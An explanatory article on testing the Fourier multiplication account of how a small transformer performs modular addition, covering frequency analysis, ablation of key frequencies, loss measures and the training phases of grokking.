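# Testing a proposed account of a neural network's algorithm with ablations and statistical controls

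## What does it mean to claim that a trained network runs a particular algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe a trained neural network's computation in terms a person can follow. Nobody writes that computation down in advance. Training adjusts the network's weights, which may number in the thousands or the billions, until the outputs are mostly right, and the finished weights explain very little by themselves. Researchers therefore propose a simpler algorithm, with named steps, that they believe the network carries out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) splits such an account into a "what", which is the algorithm, and a "where", which specifies the parts of the network that hold each of the algorithm's intermediate values.

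In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known account of this kind, for a small network that adds numbers. The task has since become a standard test case, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it canonical in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. It appeals to researchers because they can check the network on every possible input and inspect every weight.

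### The task and the network

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the only numbers are 0 to 112, and any sum of 113 or more is reduced by 113, so 100 + 50 = 150 becomes 37. The task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, each with one right answer.

The network is a transformer, like current language models, but has only one layer. Its input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. This coding carries no information about numerical order, so 36 is no closer to 37 than 90 is. The embedding, a table of weights, then replaces each one-hot vector with a list of 128 numbers.

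Attention moves information between positions. At the equals sign, each of four attention heads takes a weighted average of what stands at the other positions, and the averaging weights themselves depend on a and b. The result passes to a hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A last matrix, the neuron-logit map, turns the 512 activations into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. (Strictly, it is the product of two weight matrices, and it leaves out a path that carries information past the hidden neurons. Nanda and colleagues found that this path matters little.)

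Training measures the network's error with cross-entropy loss. The softmax function first turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, so it is close to 0 when the network is right and nearly certain. If the network gives all 113 answers equal probability, the loss is ln 113, or about 4.73, which is called the uniform loss.

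Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same split, reports about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs. Training ran for 40,000 passes through the data with strong weight decay, a penalty that pushes all weights towards zero. The network had memorised the training pairs by around pass 1,400, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". In these experiments it did not happen without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

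### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Nanda and colleagues propose that, after the jump, the network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, each number x gets the angle wx, where w = 2πk/113. With k = 1, the 113 numbers sit in order round a circle, so 100 is 100/113 of the way round and 50 is 50/113 of the way round. Adding their angles gives one full turn plus 37/113 of a turn, which is the same point on the circle as 37. Because a full turn returns to the same point, adding angles wraps the sum automatically. A higher frequency places the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order, with consecutive numbers k/113 of a turn apart.

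The network has no direct way to store an angle, so it stores the angle's cosine and sine. The proposed algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding maps a and b to cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for each of a few key frequencies.
2. The attention heads and hidden neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

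3. For every candidate answer c, the neuron-logit map computes how well c matches the sum:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The same map adds these cosines over all the key frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

The second step is the difficult one because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and a weight matrix can only scale its inputs and add them. The products must come from attention, which multiplies vectors by input-dependent weights, or from the hidden neurons' nonlinear activation function. A weight matrix can compute the products in the third step because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate c.

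Nanda and colleagues call this method Fourier multiplication. Many later authors call it the Clock algorithm, a name that Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traces to a 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues also found an alternative method, which they named Pizza.

### Why one frequency is not enough

A candidate c misses the correct answer by d = a + b − c. For the correct answer, d = 0, and the cosine of zero is 1 at every frequency, so no candidate can score higher. One frequency would therefore be enough to rank the correct answer first, but only by a narrow margin.

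One of the five key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in their main network is k = 14. At d = 8, the angle is 14 × 8 = 112 steps out of 113, one step short of a full turn, and its cosine is 0.998. In the sum 100 + 50, the wrong answer 29 would therefore score almost as high as 37. Another choice of k would not help, because 113 is prime and so every frequency has some d that lands one step from a full turn.

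A second frequency helps because its near-misses fall elsewhere. At d = 8, frequency 35 gives −0.990 and cancels the false peak. At d = 16, frequencies 14 and 35 both give high values, so a third frequency has to lower the total. Frequency 52 does this, with a value of −0.65 by direct calculation (the paper prints −0.56, apparently a slip). The table below shows the values for all five key frequencies, calculated from the formula with equal weights.

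| Frequency k | d = 0 (correct) | d = 8 | d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With equal weights, the highest total for any wrong answer is 2.59. The margin, meaning the correct answer's logit minus the largest wrong-answer logit, is 2.41. With frequency 14 alone the margin is about 0.0015, and with 14 and 35 together it is only 0.045. Softmax works on differences between logits, so a margin of 0.0015 leaves the runner-up 99.8% as probable as the right answer, while a margin of 2.41 leaves it about 9% as probable. A network could also widen a thin margin by scaling up a single cosine, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalises.

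### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The network adds by Fourier multiplication" can mean that the network gets the sums right, that it contains sines and cosines at certain frequencies, or that it uses those sines and cosines in the proposed way to get the sums right. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

A researcher can settle whether the network gets the sums right by running all 12,769 pairs, but the results don't establish which algorithm it uses. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a description with only two variables, input and output, fits any behaviour, and that a method based only on behaviour must give the same explanation for two models that behave identically but work differently inside. The addition network is fully accurate on the training pairs both after the memorising phase and at the end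 of training, yet on Nanda and colleagues' account it reaches those answers in a different way at each point.

Whether the network contains the features depends on what its internal activity correlates with. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, an October 2026 paper on grokking, measures this with a "Fourier fraction", the share of variation in the hidden features that depends only on a + b. A high value would show that information about the sum is present, but not that anything later in the network relies on it. More generally, researchers can probe a network by training a small model to read some quantity out of its activations, but *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a probe can succeed on a representation that plays no causal role in behaviour.

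A search for features can also miss features that are present. Nguyen trained a network of the same design to multiply modulo 113. Earlier work had found no sparse set of frequencies in such networks, and a search over ordinary frequencies matched none of the 512 neurons to a single frequency. When Nguyen relabelled the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition, 496 of the neurons matched.

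The strongest reading, that the network uses the features as described, is a causal claim. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what would make such a claim true. Their answer builds on a matching condition:

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, ω pairs each change to the network with a change to the algorithm, and τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The condition holds if changing the network and then translating its resulting state gives the same result as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and then running it. In the addition network, suppose a researcher overwrites the internal cosines and sines for the sum 37 with those for the sum 40. If the network runs Fourier multiplication, its answer should change to 40.

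A network that departs from the algorithm on even one input does not, strictly, implement it. In practice, researchers therefore claim a degree of faithfulness, which is how closely the account reproduces the network's behaviour. Whether a network meets the condition also depends on which translations one allows. Geiger and colleagues describe a network whose algorithm became visible only after researchers rotated the space of neuron activations, so some freedom is necessary. But researchers who allow unlimited freedom risk finding almost any algorithm in almost any system.

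Whether the claim holds also depends on the level of detail. Nguyen calls the addition algorithm "fully reverse-engineered", and Nanda and colleagues use nearly the same words. In a later paper, He and colleagues disagree, at least about the lower levels. They think the earlier work did not fully explain how the features of single neurons combine into a solution. In the simpler two-layer networks they study, individual neurons give noisy signals, and the noise cancels only across a large group. Both positions can be right, because the four steps may be a fair summary of the computation even if they leave open how 512 neurons carry out the second step.

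### What the causal claim predicts, and how ablation tests it

If the network does use the features as described, several things should be true of it:

- The formulas should fit. Waves at the key frequencies should reproduce most of the variation in the weights, the activations and the logits.
- The key frequencies should be necessary, meaning that performance falls without them.
- They should be sufficient, meaning that performance survives when they are all that remains.
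- The intermediate steps should be correct. The hidden neurons should carry cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and the neuron-logit map should read off those quantities.

None of these is strong evidence on its own. A good fit may describe features that the rest of the network doesn't use. Showing that a part is necessary may not distinguish between algorithms, since every algorithm this network could run needs the embedding. Showing that a part is sufficient doesn't rule out a second mechanism that does the same work in parallel. A rival algorithm might also produce the same pattern of logits from the same frequencies through different intermediate steps.

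Researchers usually test necessity and sufficiency by ablation, which means removing a part of the network, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, and recording what changes. They ablate the part in question to test whether it is necessary, and everything else to test whether it is sufficient. The part can be a neuron, but in the addition network it can also be a frequency, a pattern across many neurons and all 113 logits.

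The method comes from the study of brains. In the nineteenth century the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and found that animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance, as *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts. Human cases came from illness and surgery. The most famous is the patient H.M., who lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed tissue that included the hippocampus. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, such evidence is strong because it is causal, but nobody can fully rule out other explanations, such as undetected damage from before the operation.

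Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, explicitly applied the approach to neural networks. In one experiment, they disabled each hidden unit in turn in a small handwritten-digit classifier that was 94.6% accurate. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points without one unit but by only 1.4 without another. Such results can be used to rank units by importance, but they don't show what any unit computes. Showing that requires a prior hypothesis about what the unit does, and the Fourier account supplies one for each key frequency.

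Neuroscientists have also argued about how much a lesion can prove. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* quotes the neurobiologist Grobstein, who concluded that lesions can show that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour but not that it is necessary, because damage in one place may disturb healthy tissue far away. The article considers this too strong where the link between lesion and symptom is stable over time and across individuals. Ablating an artificial network avoids part of this problem, because its weights stay fixed during the test, so it cannot heal or adapt, and a researcher can restore the missing part exactly and try again. But an ablation still changes the input to every later stage, and a fall in performance may reflect that disturbance as well as the loss of the part.

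## How are the candidate frequencies found, and how well do they fit?

Under the Fourier account, the network uses a few key frequencies, but it does not specify which ones. Before training, no frequency has an advantage. Relabeling every number x as 5x modulo 113 turns each frequency into another one, and addition still works because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b). The choice therefore depends on the random starting weights and the random sample of training pairs. Researchers have to find the frequencies in the trained weights, using the discrete Fourier transform.

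### Splitting the weights into waves

Each of the embedding's 128 dimensions holds 113 values, one for each number from 0 to 112. Plotted in order, they form a curve E(x). The transform rewrites that curve as a sum of waves:

E(x) = average + the sum, for k = 1 to 56, of C_k cos(2πkx/113) + S_k sin(2πkx/113)

To get C_k, one multiplies the curve by the cosine at frequency k at each of the 113 points, adds up the products and multiplies the total by 2/113. The total is large when the curve rises and falls with the cosine, because most products are then positive, but the products mostly cancel when the two are unrelated. The same calculation with the sine gives S_k.

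The frequencies stop at 56 because higher ones repeat lower ones. At whole numbers, the cosine at frequency 113 − k has the same values as the cosine at frequency k, and the sine differs only in sign, so frequency 99 duplicates frequency 14. The average, 56 cosines and 56 sines give 113 coefficients, as many as the curve has values, so the transform loses no information. This is true for any table of weights, even a random one. It would be more interesting if a few waves were enough to reproduce nearly all of the table.

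Researchers measure the strength of each frequency by computing its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients over all 128 dimensions. For the neuron-logit map, the 113 values correspond to the candidate answers, and researchers take the norm over the 512 neurons. Waves at different frequencies are uncorrelated across the 113 numbers, so their squared norms add up to the table's total variation.

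### What the trained network contains

Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 frequencies had a sizeable norm in the embedding of their main network. Five of them, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, also appear in later parts of the network, and these are the key frequencies. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) re-analysed the released weights in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* and identified the sixth as 31. They also found that the cosine and sine parts of each key frequency are almost equally strong and almost perpendicular, so the 113 numbers lie on a nearly perfect circle for each one. The longest axis of each circle is at most 2.7% longer than its shortest.

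The candidate frequencies fit the neuron-logit map even more closely. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the map from only the five cosines and five sines, the remainder's norm was under 0.55% of the map's norm. Variation is measured by the squared norm, so the rebuilt map missed at most about 0.003% of it.

For activations and logits, the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (sum of squared errors of the fit) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

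A formula that fits perfectly scores 1, and one that fits no better than the average scores 0. The table lists Nanda and colleagues' results for four stages of the computation, where w is the angle step at one key frequency.

| Quantity | Fitted formula | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first number, four heads | 0.5 plus a difference between waves in a and waves in b, at one frequency | 97.9% to 99.1% |
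| Hidden neurons | Degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency | Over 85% for 433 of 512 neurons |
| Hidden layer, along the ten directions that the neuron-logit map reads | A multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) | 93.2% to 98.2% |
| Logits | Weighted sum of five terms cos(w(a + b − c)) | 95% |

The result for single neurons is weaker than it looks, partly because 79 neurons miss the 85% mark. A good fit also shows only that a neuron is tuned to one frequency, not that it computes the sum. The degree-2 polynomial may contain the product cos(wa) cos(wb), which equals half of cos(w(a + b)) plus half of cos(w(a − b)), so a neuron can fit well while carrying as much information about the difference as about the sum.

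The ten directions are a better test of addition because the trigonometric identity requires two products of equal size and opposite sign. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the measured coefficients are 44.6 for cos(wa) cos(wb) and −43.6 for sin(wa) sin(wb), so the unwanted difference terms almost cancel when the neuron-logit map combines the neurons.

Only five fitted coefficients reproduce 95% of the variance in the network's 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.4 million in total. Fuentes and colleagues report 96.9% for the same network with a looser formula, which gives each of the 113 answers its own coefficients on the ten waves in a + b, or 1,130 coefficients in all. They also first subtract each pair's average logit, which does not affect the softmax output. The percentage therefore depends partly on how much freedom the formula has and on what counts as variance. Even so, the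 procedure does not guarantee a high percentage. After 2,400 passes of training, well before the jump to generalising, it explained only 2.8%.

### Deciding which frequencies count

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random seed. One used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, another 40, 44 and 53, a third 31, 45, 49 and 52, and the last 17, 32, 42 and 51. The formulas fitted about as well as before. The form of the computation stays the same from one network to the next, but the frequencies change, so a researcher has to pick them afresh each time, from the same network that the later tests will examine.

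Choosing the candidate frequencies requires a rule. For these networks, Nanda and colleagues transformed the neuron-logit map and kept the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients", which leaves the cut-off to judgement. In the main network, the gap between large and small norms is so wide that almost any cut-off gives the same five frequencies. The choice of matrix matters more, since the embedding would have given six.

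Fuentes and colleagues trained six new networks and instead took a fixed number of frequencies, the five largest in each embedding. This risks including frequencies that aren't key, since four of Nanda and colleagues' five networks had only three or four key frequencies.

Fuentes and colleagues measured how far the computation at each selected frequency departs from an ideal multiplication of waves, on a scale where 0 is ideal. Of the 30 selected frequencies, 22 scored between 0.30 and 0.45, like the five key frequencies of the main network, but four scored above 0.90. Frequency 31 in the main network, which the embedding contains but the later layers barely use, scores 0.82 or 1.22, depending on a sign convention. The four outliers may be frequencies of the same kind, although Fuentes and colleagues do not test this.

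A researcher can also avoid the cut-off. In a smaller network that adds modulo 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) ranked all 15 frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then tested every possible number of top frequencies.

### Measures of concentration

Several measures reduce the norms to a single number, which makes it easier to compare networks or follow one through training.

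Nanda and colleagues measure how unevenly the norms are distributed across frequencies with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if all frequencies have equal norms and close to 1 if only one frequency has a nonzero norm. With five equal norms and 51 zeros it is 1 − 5/56, or 0.91, and with six equal norms and 50 zeros it is 0.89. In the main network, the coefficient rises sharply between about passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network loses what it memorised. But the coefficient does not depend on which frequencies have large norms. An embedding built on five frequencies and a neuron-logit map built on five different ones would both have a coefficient of 0.91, even though the network could not then work as proposed.

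*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) introduced two more measures for networks that compute modulo 97. One is Fourier frequency density, the share of cosine and sine components whose norm exceeds half of the largest one. Five equally strong key frequencies out of 56 would give 10/112, or 0.09. The cut-off at one half can exclude key frequencies. In the seed with frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, the waves that the neuron-logit map reads have strengths of about 147, 49, 58 and 97. Applied to those strengths, the rule would discard two of the four key frequencies.

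Their other measure, the Fourier coefficient ratio, divides the smaller of the cosine and sine norms by the larger at each frequency and averages the results. It is 1 if the two norms are equal at every frequency and falls towards 0 if one is much larger than the other. The average gives every frequency the same weight, so in a network with five key frequencies, 51 of the 56 ratios come from frequencies that aren't key.

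Furuta and colleagues found that addition typically gave a low density and multiplication a low ratio. Their multiplication networks used all frequencies about equally, with a bias towards cosines. But that pattern depends on the order of the numbers. When Nguyen relabelled the numbers by their discrete logarithms, just four key frequencies stood out, 2, 8, 47 and 56. A low concentration score can therefore mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong waves.

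The Fourier fraction in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, the share of hidden-layer variation that depends only on a + b, includes all frequencies, so it can't show whether a few dominate. It can also rise merely because other activity shrinks. Nor is 1 the natural target. Suppose a neuron squares the sum of two waves:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))² = 1 + ½ cos(2wa) + ½ cos(2wb) + cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b))

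A cosine of height h has variance h²/2, so the four varying terms contribute 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, for a total of 5/4. The term in a + b therefore accounts for 2/5 of the variance, and the paper gives the same value for an ideal network of such neurons. Trained networks can have a much lower fraction and still generalise. In 20 runs modulo 31, the fraction rose only from about 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to more than 90%.

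### Why a good fit is only suggestive

Frequency 31 shows that a frequency can be prominent in the embedding but matter little later on. Fuentes and colleagues found that its weights in the neuron-logit map are much smaller than those of the five key frequencies. That it matters little is an inference from the size of these weights, and only an ablation could confirm it.

The fraction of variance explained has a different weakness. It counts errors on all 113 logits, but the network's answer depends only on which logit is largest. Two invented networks show how much this difference can matter. As before, d = a + b − c is how far candidate c is from the correct answer.

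| Invented network's logits | Fitted formula | Variance explained | Sums the network gets right | Sums the formula gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cosines of d, equally strong, at ten frequencies | Five of the ten cosines | 50% | All 12,769 | All 12,769 |
| A wave of height 10 at frequency 14 that peaks at d = 8, plus 0.02 on the correct answer | The wave alone | Over 99.9999% | All 12,769 | None |

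In the first network, the formula leaves half the variance unexplained because it omits half the frequencies. Every cosine peaks at the correct answer (d = 0), so any five of them still rank it first.

In the second network, the wave reaches 10 at the wrong answer, d = 8, and 9.985 at the correct answer, one step away on the circle. An additional 0.02 at the correct answer raises it to 10.005, and the network is right every time. This addition accounts for a negligible part of the variance, so a researcher who fits a wave with a free peak position would explain almost all of the variance but miss the 0.02 that determines the answer.

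Nanda and colleagues' logit formula can't fail in this way, because its cosines all peak at the correct answer. As long as the fitted coefficients are positive, the formula gets every sum right, however poorly it matches the network, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it describes the network. Sager and colleagues report a network in which the fit explains only 57% of logit variance, yet the formula classifies every unseen pair correctly. The shared peak at the correct answer is enough to explain that accuracy.

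Loss is more informative than accuracy because it depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the main network's logits with the five fitted cosines, test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The five cosines are therefore enough to do the task without the 5% of variance they leave unexplained.

A good fit to the Clock formula does not rule out the Pizza method from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Sager and colleagues calculated that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance in idealised Pizza logits. Concentration in a few frequencies should also be compared with that of a random table, where some frequencies will be larger than others by chance.

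## What happens when the frequencies are removed, or when everything else is?

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network's answers depend on the fitted waves by deleting waves from the logits of their main network and measuring the loss again. They deleted the key frequencies to test whether these were necessary, and everything else to test whether the key frequencies were sufficient.

### How to remove a frequency from the logits

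1. Run the network on all 113 × 113 pairs and record the logits. Each candidate answer c then has its own 113 × 113 table, with one entry for each pair (a, b).
2. Apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform to each table. This rewrites the table as a weighted sum of 12,769 components, each of which multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b. A constant counts as a wave here.
3. Set the weights of the chosen components to zero in all 113 tables.
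4. Reverse the transform to get a new set of logits.
5. Apply the softmax function and compute the loss.

Zero is an easy choice of replacement here because each of these waves averages zero over the inputs. The choice is harder for other parts of a network.

Each frequency has eight components. Four depend on only one number: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The other four are products of a wave in a and a wave in b, such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Five key frequencies therefore have 40 components, 20 of which are products. Nanda and colleagues kept 40 components in the sufficiency test and deleted everything else, but they also give a count of 20 for the components with a sizeable norm in the trained network's logits. Keeping 20 or 40 should make little difference to that network, since the components that depend on only one number have almost vanished from its logits.

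Even 20 components are more than the proposed algorithm needs. The four products at one frequency can be recombined into the cosine and sine of w(a + b) and the cosine and sine of w(a − b), and the algorithm uses only the first two. A test that keeps all four also keeps any waves in the difference a − b.

The deletion happens at the network's output, so it affects no later computation. For the same reason, it tests only what the logits contain, not how the network computed them.

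### Removing one frequency, and removing all of them

Before any deletion, the main network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the probability on the correct answer was typically about one four-millionth below 1. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting any one of the other 51 did no harm. This is a first comparison, but a proper control would have to match the frequencies for size. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸.

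A frequency can be necessary for a low loss without being necessary for right answers. The idealised network from earlier adds five equally strong cosines and has a margin of 2.41. Removing frequency 52 cuts the margin to 0.76, removing frequency 14 cuts it to 1.46, and removing any one of the other three leaves it between those values. The margin stays positive, so the network still gets every answer right. If the five cosines are scaled up until the loss is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, removing one raises the loss to between about 0.0002 and 0.01, which is hundreds to tens of thousands of times higher, but causes no wrong answers.

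Removing all the key frequencies together is far more destructive. Nanda and colleagues report both tests for the four networks that they trained from other random seeds:

| Seed | Key frequencies | Original loss | Key frequencies removed | Everything else removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
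| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The results are similar across all four networks, even though their key frequencies differ. Keeping only the key frequencies lowers each network's loss by 70% to 74%.

### Why the loss can exceed 4.73

If deleting the key frequencies left all 113 logits equal, the loss would be 4.73, the same as for a uniform guess. All four networks do worse than that. Seed 2's loss of 11 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 60,000 on the correct answer, compared with 1 in 113 for a uniform guess. To reach a loss this high, the network must strongly favor wrong answers over the correct one rather than treat all answers as equally likely.

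The leftover logits can have this effect even if they are unrelated to the correct answer. Suppose they vary randomly with a standard deviation of s. The expected loss is then roughly 4.73 + s²/2, because the loss rises more on pairs where the correct answer's logit happens to be low than it falls on pairs where it happens to be high. An s of about 1 is enough to raise the loss to 5.2. How far the loss exceeds 4.73 therefore depends on the size of the remaining logits and is a poor guide to the importance of what was removed.

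The highest loss in the paper, 24.3, came when Nanda and colleagues set the output of the attention heads to zero. But any method of addition needs the heads to bring the two numbers together, so this result doesn't favour the Fourier account over a rival.

### Replacing parts with their formulas

Nanda and colleagues also deleted activity inside the network in some tests, and in others replaced a part's real output with the value that the fitted formula predicts. If the formula captures what matters about the part, this replacement should hardly change the loss.

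| Change to the main network | Loss | Relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted degree-2 polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | +3% |
| Replace the attention heads' sigmoid function with a straight-line fit | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | −12% |
| Keep only the ten hidden-layer directions that the neuron-logit map reads | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | −50% |
| Keep only the neurons' terms in a + b | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | −77% |
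| Set the path around the hidden layer to zero | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ | +278% |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 | about 22 million times higher |

The polynomials leave up to 15% of the variance of these 433 neurons unexplained. Replacing the neurons with the polynomials had no effect on accuracy and almost none on the loss, so the unexplained variance apparently contributed very little to the network's performance.

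The test that keeps only the terms in a + b is stricter and closes the gap left by the 20 product components. A neuron's polynomial also contains waves in a, in b and in a − b, which the algorithm doesn't use. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all of them, the loss fell by 77%. In the unaltered network, a small part of the waves in a − b reaches the logits. Along the cosine direction for frequency 52, the two products have coefficients of 60.5 and −65.5. Because these differ in size, they leave a wave in a − b about 4% as strong as the wanted wave.

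Keeping only the ten directions is a less independent test than it looks, because they account for nearly all of the neuron-logit map. Activity outside them hardly reaches the logits through that map, so removing it was unlikely to do much damage. Removing the ten directions instead is more informative. The loss is then 5.27, so the rest of the hidden layer's activity evidently can't do the task.

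### Why deleting most of the output can help

Removing most of the network's output components improves its performance. Nanda and colleagues regard those components as noise that the network has not fully cleared away. Such noise can raise the average loss even if it helps as often as it hurts. Suppose it widens the gap between the correct answer and its rivals by 1.9 on half the pairs and narrows it by 1.9 on the other half. When the loss is close to zero, widening the gap divides the loss by 6.7, and narrowing it multiplies the loss by 6.7. The average loss is then 3.4 times what it would be without the noise, so removing the noise would lower it by about 70%, roughly the observed change.

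Comparing losses this small by percentage is misleading. Near zero, the loss falls exponentially as the gap between the correct answer's logit and the others widens. If every pair had the same loss and only one strong competing answer, a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ would mean a gap of 15.2, and 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ would mean a gap of 16.4. The 70% improvement therefore corresponds to an 8% wider gap, and multiplying every logit by 1.08 would have lowered the loss by the same amount.

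Rises and falls in the loss should be treated with the same caution. Nanda and colleagues take the 77% fall as confirmation that the logits come from the trigonometric identities, but they set aside the 278% rise from zeroing the path around the hidden layer because the baseline is so small. The two changes shift the gap by about the same amount, 1.5 and 1.3. It is safer to conclude that neither matters much and that both are tiny compared with the damage from removing the ten directions.

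Numerical precision is another problem. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the project, Nanda notes that the smallest nonzero loss for one pair in the usual 32-bit number format is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Anything much smaller rounds to zero. In that format, an average of 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ could mean that 61% of pairs had the smallest nonzero loss and the rest had zero. Nanda's training code avoided this by converting the logits to a more precise format before computing the loss. When he left out the conversion, the loss curve showed large spikes. A pair whose loss rounds to zero also has a gradient of zero, so training proceeds as if the pair were not in the data. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues also attribute such spikes to rounding. They find that rounding stops the gradients for the different answers from summing to zero, as they should,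 which makes the last layer's weights drift.

### Following the frequencies through training

Nanda and colleagues turned the two deletions into measures they could apply to copies of the network saved throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. To compute it, they kept the 20 product components and the constant, which holds each answer's average logit. Excluded loss, which they measured on the training pairs, is the loss when only the key frequencies are removed.

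The test uses training pairs because the network gets them right both early and late, but may do so by different methods. Nanda and colleagues expected memorised answers to be spread across the 12,769 components, so deleting a few would barely affect them. Answers that come from Fourier multiplication depend on the few components being deleted and should get much worse. A rising excluded loss is therefore a sign of progress towards the algorithm.

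In the main network the measures moved as follows:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls with training loss | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The important finding is that during the middle phase, circuit formation, the network's answers on the training pairs came to depend more and more on the key frequencies, while for 8,000 passes neither training loss nor test loss showed any sign of change. Test loss dropped only afterwards. On this account, remnants of memorisation were still spoiling the answers to unseen pairs, and generalisation became visible once weight decay had removed them. This fits the sum of the squared weights, which fell gradually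 during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup.

A run without weight decay supports the interpretation. That network memorised the training pairs but never generalised, and its excluded loss did not rise, so training for a long time is not enough to make excluded loss rise.

The phases depend on the set-up. The networks trained from all five seeds had memorised the training pairs by about pass 1,400, but their later phases came at different times. Networks trained on at least 60% of all pairs generalised immediately.

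### Frequencies chosen in hindsight

Both measures use a list of key frequencies taken from the finished network. A researcher watching a network train doesn't have that list yet, so the measures can't be used to forecast the jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no threshold for predicting when it will come.

The list also limits what the measures can detect. If a network briefly relied on frequencies 5 and 20 before dropping them for others, excluded loss would stay low during that period and restricted loss would stay high, just as they would if the network were memorising. The network would then appear to have gone straight from memorising to using its final frequencies.

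To avoid relying on a list of frequencies chosen with hindsight, Nanda and colleagues computed excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies at every point in training and took the highest value. They report that the curves were broadly similar to the originals, so hindsight is unlikely to have produced the main pattern. Chance will somewhat inflate the highest of 56 values, so a small rise in this version would mean less than one in the original.

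Excluded loss is measured on the training pairs, but computing it also requires the test pairs, because the Fourier transform needs the complete table of logits. Nanda acknowledges in the earlier write-up that this technically makes the measure a function of the test data, and suggests that fitting the waves to the training pairs alone would probably be enough.

### Later evidence on the three phases

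Later papers also report that useful structure appears before the jump in test accuracy, but some report that this structure starts forming earlier and that weight decay plays a different role.

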